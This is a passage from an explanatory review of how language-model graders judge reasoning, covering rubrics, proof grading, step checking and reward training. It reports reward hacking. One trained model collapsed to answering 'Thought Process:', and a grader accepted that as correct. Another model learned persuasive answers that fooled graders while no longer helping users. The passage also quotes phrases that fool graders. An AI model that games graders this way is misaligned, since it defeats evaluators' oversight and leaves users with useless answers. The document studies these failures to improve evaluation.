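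A strict inference criterion can also fail sound reasoning. The sound answer in the previous section explained that bleeding had depleted the man's iron, but it never mentioned chronic disease, so it would fail the criterion about ruling that disease out. This is fair only if the question asked for alternatives, not just the cause of the anaemia.

Med Evidence Bench has a similar problem, because its criteria for stating a rule required a named source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts were only requests to interpret the case. Every system scored higher on applying rules than on stating them with a source, so some answers probably reached a sound conclusion but lost points for the missing citation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit.

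Reference answers have the same gaps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders given only reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several graders doesn't help, because they all make the same error.

Whether two grading rules are equivalent can be a matter of judgment. In Wu and colleagues' study, an expert's rule described air particles moving faster when a ball warms up, while Mixtral's version described them moving slower when it cools. The two are scientifically equivalent, but the researchers note that a student who can explain cooling may not understand heating.

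### Which rubrics test reasoning?

A rubric tests reasoning when an answer can't earn the points for the justification without making the inference. For the anaemia case, that means changes like these:

| Criterion that rewards a mention | Criterion that tests an inference |
|---|---|
| Mentions the blood in the stool | Explains that losing blood removes iron from the body |
| Considers other causes | Names another plausible cause and a finding that counts against it |
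| Concludes that the man has iron deficiency | Supports that conclusion with at least one sound argument from the findings |

The answer in which lost red cells leave their iron behind would fail the criterion about losing blood, because that criterion specifies the direction of the inference. The criterion about other causes leaves the choice of alternative open, so an answer can meet it with an argument the rubric's author hadn't thought of. The grader still needs enough medical knowledge to judge that argument.

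The rubric should score the conclusion separately from the justification. It should also specify whether a step can earn points when an earlier step it depends on is wrong. An exam might reasonably give some credit for correct reasoning from a misread value, but a test of whether a system is safe to use on patients should not.

The grader also needs instructions on how much to infer. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) has a good rule: accept any wording that conveys the required concept, but give no credit if the grader has to fill gaps. This addresses the demand for particular words and the over-inferring that Zhai describes, although the prompt alone doesn't show that graders follow it.

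Experts take longer to write rubrics of this kind, and markers will disagree about them more often than about keywords, so it helps to have two experts apply the inference criteria to the same answers before a model does. If they can't agree on whether an answer makes the inference, the criterion needs rewriting, and until then a high score from the model is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

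## Does checking the reasoning step by step solve it?

Checking the reasoning step by step solves only part of the problem. Graders catch more faults when they examine an argument closely, but they still give high marks to some proofs with fatal errors, and strict checking rejects many correct answers. People use "step by step" for three different remedies: letting the grader write out its own reasoning before the verdict, having it examine every step of the answer, and using a check that doesn't depend on the grader's judgment, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

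The answer about the 70-year-old man reaches the right diagnosis but claims that lost red cells leave their iron behind in the body. A grader that reasons at length could work out the diagnosis itself, find that it matches, and never examine that claim. A grader that checks each step has to judge the claim, though it may judge wrongly. A proof checker would apply fixed rules, but someone would first have to translate the medicine into logic.

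### Letting the grader reason for longer

When graders used reasoning and a majority vote of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B passed fewer of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses (50.9% on average, down from 66.8%), but Qwen2.5-7B passed more (40.4%, up from 12.6%). On the general-knowledge questions of Multi-subject RLVR, the rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and rose from 9.0% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two Llama models improved on nearly every benchmark. Although Qwen2.5-72B improved on average, its highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark rose from 90.9% to 97.0%.

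Voting can only remove errors that vary from one run to the next. If a grader passes a particular bad answer 40% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts will pass it 32% of the time, but if the grader passes it 60% of the time, the majority will pass it 68% of the time. Zhao and colleagues compared reasoning plus voting with a single verdict without reasoning, so their results don't separate the two effects. They sampled with little randomness, which makes the five verdicts similar, so the reasoning probably accounts for most of the change.

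Extra reasoning looks more useful when the answer contains an argument to examine. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models score 48 olympiad proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. Most of the proofs contained deliberate errors. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Turning on extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa from 0.23 to 0.63 and reduced its average error from 2.4 points to 1.4. The model scored the proofs about two points too high on average without the reasoning, and about 0.6 points too low with it.

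By contrast, taking the majority of 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt, averaged across the models. A grader that misjudges a proof will often make the same mistake in all 16 attempts, so the majority vote doesn't correct it.

### Grading proofs, where the justification is the whole answer

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a reference, so a grader has to judge the argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers then varied the grading model, its instructions and the material it received.

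The best model was o3, and its accuracy depended heavily on the material:

| Material given to o3 | Average error (points) | Average over- or under-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | +0.01 |

Ma and colleagues call the last design ProofGrader. Its scores came within one point of the experts' on 77.7% of the proofs. Two experts scoring the same proof independently were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

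That comparison probably makes ProofGrader look better than it is. It used the same marking schemes as the experts, and when the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error in a single run rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also consult a model's judgment of each proof before scoring it, which may have brought their scores closer to a model's.

o3 graded one of its own proofs, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With them, it found that the proof relied on an inequality that fails when some of the numbers involved are greater than 1 in absolute value, and so gave it 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated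 presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

A reference solution should matter most when the grader can't solve the problem itself, and the results fit this. On problems where o3's own proof had earned 2 points or less, o3 without the extra material scored proofs 1.4 points too high on average. It could follow each line but was poor at judging how much of the proof was still missing.

Ma and colleagues also split the grading into stages. The grader first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a score. This reduced o4-mini's average scoring error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. A strong reasoning model may already look for errors before scoring. If so, a separate stage adds little and could make the model commit to a mistake early.

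Even with all this help, ProofGrader over-credited 10.8% of the proofs by more than a point and under-credited 12.2%. The researchers read 50 of the proofs with large grading errors and found that some of the over-credited ones closely followed the marking scheme's structure, with the expected sections and lemmas, although their central claim was false. These proofs matched the expected answer on the surface, as in the medical and legal examples, but through their structure rather than their vocabulary.

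### When the first error is fatal

In a proof for a 2024 Asian Pacific olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 simplified the problem by claiming that an expression is never negative. The claim has counterexamples, so the simplification fails and the steps after it prove nothing about the original problem. Ma and colleagues use this case to illustrate how ProofGrader misclassifies a fatal error as a missing justification and awards partial credit.

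The same grader also made the reverse mistake. Another of DeepSeek-R1's proofs began with incorrect equations, then started again and reached a valid classification of the solutions. Experts mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader deducted so many points for the abandoned attempt that the proof scored near zero. An error invalidates a proof only if the conclusion depends on it, so a grader that counts errors without tracing what depends on them will be too lenient with some proofs and too harsh with others.

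Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench, a test that uses proofs containing errors of known severity. Its human-made part is the 48 proofs described above, for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers started from correct solutions, chose a target score for each, and inserted errors that lowered it to that score under the marking scheme. The errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 slips in calculation and 6 incomplete justifications. Claude Opus 4.6 produced another 200 proofs by inserting errors, then criticising and revising its own work until each proof seemed to deserve its target score.

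Some of the errors are easy to overlook. One problem asks for a proof that, for fixed positive integers k and d and every sufficiently large odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. In the example the researchers gave Claude, the proof correctly shows this for the last k digits but leaves out the short remark that nᵏ has no other digits, so it loses one of seven points. Nothing in the proof is false, so a grader that only looks for false statements would give it full marks.

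A proof loses far more points for an error in a fundamental step, because the researchers usually deduct points on later criteria as well. A grader that marks each criterion separately will still credit the later steps. That may be one reason why 18 of the 20 graders scored the proofs too generously on average, by up to 3.1 points. But the scores would also be too high if the graders had failed to detect the errors at all.

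No grader reached a kappa of 0.70 with the human scores, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, while two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. Without that material, no grader exceeded 0.53. There were only 48 proofs, so small differences between graders mean little, but most of the models agreed less with the human scores without the material. A few of the smaller ones agreed more without it, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution.

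Ospanov and colleagues propose a more structured way to use extra computation. Their method, MABGrader, has a model argue for each possible score from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument is. It works in rounds. In round t it chooses the score g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / N_g),

where N_g is the number of times it has already examined g, and c sets how strongly it favours scores it has rarely examined. The method therefore returns to promising scores but doesn't neglect the others entirely.

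With 16 rounds, this gave 26.4% higher agreement and 14% less error than ProofGrader's prompt with a majority vote of 16. These figures average the relative gains of four models, and the gains were very uneven:

| Model | Kappa, ProofGrader's prompt with vote | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

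The method did not improve the best grader's agreement. It seems to bring weaker graders closer to the level the best one already reaches with a plain prompt, which is still below that of the human experts.

### Students' work is harder to check

Language models wrote the proofs in Ma and colleagues' study, and Trojan-Bench consists of altered reference solutions. Students write differently, and *RealMath-Eval* suggests that this matters for grading. It contains 224 handwritten answers from high-school examinations, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections. Four graders received the reference solution and a rubric with points for each step, and were told to analyse the student's steps against the rubric before giving a score.

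The researchers also had models of different strengths write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems. The table shows how often each grader's score was wrong by two points or more, which usually means the grader missed a substantial step or gave credit for one that wasn't there.

| Grader | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
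| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker re-scored 50 of the students' answers and never differed from the first by two points, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

The researchers examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors. In 26, it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning after a calculation error when the rubric allowed none. In another 20, it disagreed with the human markers about logical rigour, typically by not penalising a gap such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout.

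*RealMath-Eval* attributes the gap between grading students' solutions and grading models' solutions to the greater variety of human errors. Changing the solutions' surface style didn't close the gap. Part of it could also arise if more of the model-written answers were entirely right or entirely wrong, which would make them easier to score. Either way, tests that use only model-written solutions, as most of those described so far do, may overestimate how well graders check students' reasoning.

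### Sound steps can still make an unsound argument

A grader that checked every step perfectly could still pass a bad argument, because an argument also has to address the question and lead to the stated answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that require several facts. One question was whether the director of *Please Give* or of *Moonstruck* was born first. A model correctly found that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck* and that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*. It correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then gave *Please Give* as its answer.

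Chu and colleagues describe a response with three quantities, each equal to 1 or 0:

- L = 1 if the evidence and the earlier steps support every step
- A = 1 if the steps pursue what the question asks for
- C = 1 if the steps, taken as true, establish the stated answer

A reliable response needs L × A × C = 1. Step-by-step checking measures only L, so it misses the failure in the film example, where L and A are 1 but C is 0.

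Human annotators labelled 2,598 responses by three models. In 313 of them the steps failed to address the question or to establish the answer, and in 145 of those 313 every individual step was sound. The 145 cases fall into three groups. The examples here are invented, for a question about the cause of the 70-year-old man's anaemia:

| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The steps pursue a different question | 51 | Shows correctly how severe the anaemia is. Answer: moderate anaemia. |
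| The steps stop too early | 25 | Shows correctly that his iron stores are low. Answer: a bleeding gut. |
| The steps establish one answer and the response gives another | 69 | Shows correctly that a bleeding gut has used up his iron. Answer: vitamin B12 deficiency. |

Programs that compare each claim with the evidence are poorly suited to finding these faults. Chu and colleagues tried three of them, set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the reliable responses, and the best caught 11.0% of the 145 cases. At the same setting, a model that checked only whether the steps pursued the question caught 42.1%, and one that checked only whether they established the answer caught 42.8%. The first was best at catching responses that pursued a different question (two thirds of them), and the second was best at catching those whose answer contradicted their own steps (56.5%).

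Comparing the answers with the reference answer would have caught most of these cases, because 132 of the 145 responses gave a wrong answer. The other 13, about 0.5% of all responses, would have passed both that comparison and a perfect check of the individual steps. The annotators more often found an unsupported step in an argument that otherwise led to its answer, which happened in 371 responses. So for short factual arguments, an accurate step checker and a comparison with the reference answer would together catch nearly everything. When there is no reference answer, the two extra questions about the whole argument become much more important.

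### What strict checking costs

A step checker can also be too strict. Even a small false rejection rate per step adds up over a long argument, as the tests with altered solutions showed. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured the effects in a complete system. One model solves a problem, a second rewrites the solution as a chain of steps and gives a reason for each, and other models check the steps. The system tries to repair steps that fail, then certifies the answer if every step passes and otherwise declines to answer.

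They tested it with small open models on 100 science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, on the 30 AIME problems of 2025, and on 100 MATH problems. The table shows the results for their main configuration over three runs. The last row, derived from the others, compares the number of correct first answers with the number of correct answers certified.

| | GPQA | AIME 2025 | MATH |
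|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 56.3% | 48.9% | 96.7% |
| Attempts that ended in a certified answer | 35.0% | 21.1% | 86.7% |
| Certified answers that were correct | 87.6% | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| Correct first answers lost | at least 46% | at least 59% | at least 12% |

On GPQA, a certified answer was far more likely to be correct than an unchecked one, but the system failed to certify almost half of the correct answers. On MATH, where nearly all the answers were already correct, certification improved accuracy by less than two percentage points.

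The last row isn't a false rejection rate. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers may have come with bad arguments, and the system was right to decline those. More importantly, many answers failed before a checker had judged them. Of the 300 GPQA attempts, 112 ended in a technical error, usually because the software stalled. In a separate test run, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion never reached a checker because the second model failed to produce a valid chain of steps. The study therefore can't show how often the checkers rejected a sound argument.

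Checking also took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system wrote about 8.5 times as much text as a single solution requires, and it processed 19 times as much if the text the models read is included. Gupta and colleagues compared this with a much simpler method that writes about the same amount of text. It generates eight solutions and answers only if all eight agree. This method also answered 35% of the GPQA questions, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. Step checking scored 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better.

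Agreement between eight solutions doesn't show whether the argument is sound, however, so step checking might still be worthwhile if it produced arguments that people could trust. To test this, Gupta and colleagues had an outside model read the 105 certified GPQA arguments without the answer key. It rejected 34 of them, including 25 whose final answer was correct. The model saw a shortened version of each argument, and no human checked its verdicts, so some of the 25 may have been sound. Still, the result suggests that correct answers with faulty justifications can pass even a system designed to check every step.

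### Checks that do not depend on a grader's opinion

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly with a proof assistant such as Lean, which is widely used. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so confident wording and familiar structure don't affect the result.

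The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into formal language. In 2025 Ma and colleagues described automatic translation as brittle and extremely challenging, and gave this as one of their two reasons for working on proofs in ordinary language. Translation may have improved since then, but someone still has to check the formal statement against the original problem, as Gupta and colleagues point out. If the translator writes "for some n" where the problem has "for every n", Lean may correctly accept a proof of a much easier theorem.

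If a model fills a gap while translating a student's proof into Lean, Lean will accept the result, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the student's argument was sound. If the translation fails, the translator may be at fault. A formal check can therefore certify a theorem more reliably than it can grade a written proof. For the check to be useful in grading, the translator would have to keep the student's steps and gaps unchanged.

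### How much of this applies to medicine and law?

Medicine and law have no proof checker like Lean that can verify a whole argument. A logic program could confirm that a diagnosis follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of the patient. The false claim about lost red cells is one such premise, and rejecting it takes medical knowledge.

Programs can still check parts of an argument. They can recalculate a clinical index, compare a quoted test result with the patient's record, or look up whether a cited article of law exists. Looking up the articles would have exposed the ones Claude invented in its judgment for the Polish exam, but not its misreading of Article 107(3), because that article exists.

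The experiments above used mathematics, science questions and general facts, so whether step checking by language models works as well in these fields is mostly inference. A detailed marking scheme probably helps here too. CLExEval's graders had only the name of the correct diagnosis. A list of the alternatives a good answer must rule out would have given them something to check the differential reasoning against.

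Medical and legal arguments are also harder to check because their steps are often only probable. If each of five independent steps is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 59%, so a grader could reasonably accept every step and still doubt the conclusion. A medical argument can also fail because it omits a rival diagnosis, and checking the steps it does include won't reveal the omission.

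Strict checking may also wrongly reject more arguments in these fields. In Gupta and colleagues' system, 44% of the faults the checkers reported were hidden premises, meaning unstated assumptions that the argument depends on. Doctors and lawyers leave a lot unstated when they write for colleagues, so a checker that objects to every hidden premise would fail many arguments that an expert would accept. It would probably be more useful for the grader to list the doubtful steps and for an expert to decide which ones matter. A false alarm would then take some of the expert's time, but it wouldn't fail a sound answer.

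## What happens when models and graders are trained on these verdicts?

A model trained on a grader's verdicts learns to write more of the kinds of answers the grader wrongly passes, because each pass earns a reward. Developers also train graders with rewards, and when they reward only correct verdicts, the reasons graders give for their verdicts get worse.

### How training multiplies a small error

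In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a model writes several answers to the same question and the grader scores each one. A common version called GRPO converts the score r of answer i into

A_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Training then makes every word of an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. Suppose a model writes four answers about the woman with chest pain. Only one names pulmonary embolism, and that answer wrongly treats a clear X-ray as proof of a clot. A grader that compares conclusions gives it 1 and the others 0, so its A_i is 1.73. Training therefore reinforces the false sentence about the X-ray as strongly as the correct diagnosis.

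An invented example shows how quickly a grading error can spread. At first, 1% of a model's answers are an empty phrase, and the grader passes 90% of those. The rest are real attempts. Half of them are right, and the grader passes exactly that half. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows in proportion to its pass rate.

| Round | Empty answers | Answers the grader passes | Answers that are right |
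|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 56% | 42% |
| 8 | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| 12 | 92% | 87% | 4% |

Real training is messier, but whether it favors empty phrases still depends only on whether they pass more often than real attempts. If the grader passed 40% of the empty phrases, they would disappear in this example. On harder questions, where only 20% of the real attempts were right, they would still replace the real attempts. A false acceptance rate that is harmless on easy questions can therefore ruin training on hard ones.

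*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training can raise the scores a grader gives by exploiting the grader's bias alone. Researchers call this reward hacking when true quality stays flat or falls. Random grading errors tend to average out over many answers. Equal leniency toward every answer also does little harm, because GRPO subtracts the average score. Bias is dangerous when it favours some answers over others for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a familiar opening phrase.

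### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

The empty phrases that Zhao and colleagues tested on graders came from a training run of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, while Qwen2.5-72B graded its answers against reference answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 new questions, the trained model's whole answer was "Thought Process:" 94% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 3% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B graded about 90% of the answers as correct.

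The training collapsed despite a small penalty for drifting from the original model. But another run did not collapse, so a weak grader doesn't always lead to collapse.

Anyone who read a few of these answers would have noticed the problem. A model that had learned to attach bad arguments to correct diagnoses would be much harder to spot, because its answers would be normal in length and their conclusions would match the reference.

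Blocking the known phrases would probably not help for long. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of their phrases, and tested a few on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50% of the GSM8K arithmetic questions and "mental process" to 16%.

### Graders that reason before they score

Some requests, such as those for advice or a short story, have no reference answer, so the grader has to judge quality directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether graders that reason before scoring are a safer source of reward for such tasks, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

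The researchers used one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on these scores. Some of the small graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained three other models on the small graders' scores. Both the small graders and gpt-oss-120b scored these models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

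When the graders didn't reason, most of the trained models eventually got the top score from their own grader. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave these models rose at first and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the grader a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request didn't prevent it either.

When the graders reasoned, both scores rose. But the researchers read more than 100 answers by one of the highest-scoring models and found that they no longer helped the user and served only to persuade a grader. The researchers tried several changes to gpt-oss-120b's prompt, including warnings about such answers, but it still gave them high scores. The high-scoring model also outranked several leading systems of 2025 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

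The small graders probably learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so answers that fooled one also fooled the other. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues. They trained some reasoning graders only to match gpt-oss-120b's scores, without showing them its reasoning, and models trained on those graders did not score well with gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may also share weaknesses. A second grader is a poor safeguard if it is closely related to the first, and someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

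The two graders' agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict how it would score the models trained with them. A 14-billion-parameter grader that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (Krippendorff's alpha 0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter grader that did (0.86). Yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the models trained with the larger grader and a high score to the Llama model trained with the smaller one.

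### Using rubric scores as the reward

A developer can also reward the reasoning directly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tested this in mathematics with a grader that scored the reasoning against a rubric for each problem. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this reduced miracle steps (unexplained jumps to a correct result) by 71%. It also improved results on all four benchmarks, with especially large gains on measures that check the reasoning as well as the answer.

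*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways rubric scores can still go wrong. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. In the study's test of the second problem, strong graders preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared the answers without it. Stronger grading during training reduced this preference for the original but didn't eliminate it.

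The anaemia case shows how this could happen. Suppose the rubric gives a point for each alternative cause that the answer argues against. A model could earn ten points by ruling out ten diseases that no doctor would have considered. Every argument might be sound, but the answer would be less useful to a doctor than one that ruled out only anaemia of chronic disease.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for such problems. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from a different model family score the same answers. A rise in the training grader's scores while the stronger grader's scores fall is a warning sign. A grader that is always too harsh or too lenient by the same amount can't produce this pattern, because all its scores shift equally. But Liu and colleagues' results show that the method can fail when answers fool both graders, because both sets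 of scores then rise.

*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

### Giving credit to single steps

Even a good rubric score gives sound and unsound steps the same reward if it applies to a whole answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this matters by having a language model judge every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have been rewarded. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalised.

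The 18.2% may be too high. By these judgments, half of the 388 solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. In the *C²-Faith* tests, even the most careful grader wrongly flagged about 10% of sound steps. The solutions had about five steps each, and at that error rate a judge would find fault with 41% of flawless five-step solutions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found right answers with wrong steps to be extremely rare, though it and the study that produced the 18.2% both relied on language models for these judgments.

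Xie and colleagues' remedy attaches each rubric item to the step it concerns. Some items describe a step a good solution should contain, some describe a known error, and others give a bonus for an especially good idea. The expected steps share 0.8 points, and the known errors share a penalty of 1 point. In the anaemia case, a rubric with four expected steps and one known error would give 0.2 points for each expected step. Only the step claiming that lost red cells leave their iron behind would lose the 1 point. The method then compares each step's points with those of the same-numbered step in other answers to the problem, and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.

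This gave the best average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer only (DAPO, a method similar to GRPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole answer | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer plus rubric points for single steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. On AIME 2025, the model trained with step-level points gave a right answer with no wrong steps in 14 of 30 solutions (46.7%), compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) for the model trained with whole-answer scores. That difference could easily be chance. None of the step-level model's 14 right answers had a wrong step, but neither did the untrained model's four right answers.

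A larger sample of 960 answers suggests that whole-answer rubric scores reward visible effort. The model trained on them averaged 25.4 self-correcting phrases per answer, up from 0.9 before training, and 48.1% of its answers went round in circles. The model trained with step-level points averaged 14.8 such phrases, and 26.5% of its answers went round in circles. However, the untrained model already went round in circles in 56.8% of its answers, by a definition that also counts repeated headings and paragraphs. The comparison also leaves out the model trained only on final answers, so some of the extra self-correction may come from reinforcement learning in general.

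Keeping the rubric points separate from the reward for the final answer doesn't seem to stop a model from gaining by gaming the rubric, though Xie and colleagues argue that it does. The points still add to the reward for each step, so if the grader wrongly credits a step, the model will write more steps like it. A model can also exploit the format. When the researchers left out the comparison between answers, the model began putting its whole solution into a single step, and accuracy fell to 56.8%.

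### What outcome-only training does to a grader

Developers often train graders by reinforcement learning too. The grader compares two answers, writes its reasons and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't, so a grader that checks the evidence gets the same reward as one that reaches the same verdict from a superficial clue.

Wang and colleagues trained two groups of graders, changing only the reward. They rewarded one group only for reaching the right verdict (outcome-only training) and the other for both reaching the right verdict and giving the experts' reasons. They then measured rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that the grader also gave.

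| Grader | General comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Outcome-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the share was 0.05%. Verdict accuracy was almost the same during both kinds of training, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline in the quality of the reasons.

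*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar decline in variety. An outcome-only grader used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for a grader whose reward also depended on its reasons. The outcome-only grader relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other grader used "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often.

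### Why the two rewards have to work together

Wang and colleagues multiply the two parts of the reward:

reward = reasons score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The reasons score is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the list:

reasons score = (sum of P_k over the matching reasons) / number of expert reasons.

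Here k is a matching reason's position in the grader's list, and P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the grader found two of them. If those two are first and third in its list, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. A grader that starts with generic praise therefore loses credit even if it names the real fault later.

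The next table compares possible rewards, with the reasons score simplified to 1 or 0. The last column uses the formula from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which adds a bonus b, between 0 and 1, when the reasons are good.

| Verdict | Reasons | Verdict only | Reasons only | Product | Verdict plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + b |
| Right | Don't match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
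| Wrong | Match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Don't match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the graders then gave verdicts that contradicted their reasons. This could happen because, as the table shows, a wrong verdict didn't reduce the reward. A grader trained this way might correctly note that a clear X-ray doesn't prove a clot, then pass the answer anyway. With the product, a grader is rewarded only if its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches.

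The bonus formula is milder, since a lucky guess with useless reasons still earns 1. But it also gives nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict, and an experiment found a small benefit from withholding the bonus in that case. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a grader with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.6% accuracy across seven benchmarks with outcome-only training, 62.8% with a bonus for good reasons regardless of the verdict, and 63.4% with the bonus only after a right verdict. (The paper gives the last average as 64.8%, but its seven printed scores average 63.4%.)

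The product formula brought larger gains. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter grader's accuracy rose from 70.0% with outcome-only training to 79.1%, and a 30-billion-parameter grader's rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether graders detect subtle errors despite differences in style, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points, respectively.

Rationale consistency rose by 0.12 on general comparisons like those in training, but by only 0.014 on creative writing with different annotators. The grader may have partly learned what the training annotators usually mentioned. Consistency on creative writing was still much higher than after outcome-only training, so the combined reward at least prevented a decline.

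### Do better reasons make a better source of reward?

Both teams also used their graders to train other models, which they tested on Arena-Hard. In Wang and colleagues' test, a model trained with the improved grader scored 69.1% on creative writing, and one trained with the outcome-only grader scored 62.0%. On hard requests the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. In the other team's test, four language models preferred the answers of the model trained with the improved grader in 52% of comparisons and the other model's answers in 39%.

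These results are encouraging, but Arena-Hard relies on language models as graders, and Liu and colleagues showed that a model can do very well on its creative-writing part with useless answers. Tasks whose answers a program can check provide better evidence. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, each grader picked the answer it judged best from eight by the same model. On HumanEval+, where tests determine whether code works, the improved grader's picks were correct 86.0% of the time and the outcome-only grader's 75.0%. The model's average without selection was 77.1%, so the outcome-only grader did slightly worse than picking at random. On competition-style mathematics, the gap between the graders was only 1.6 points.

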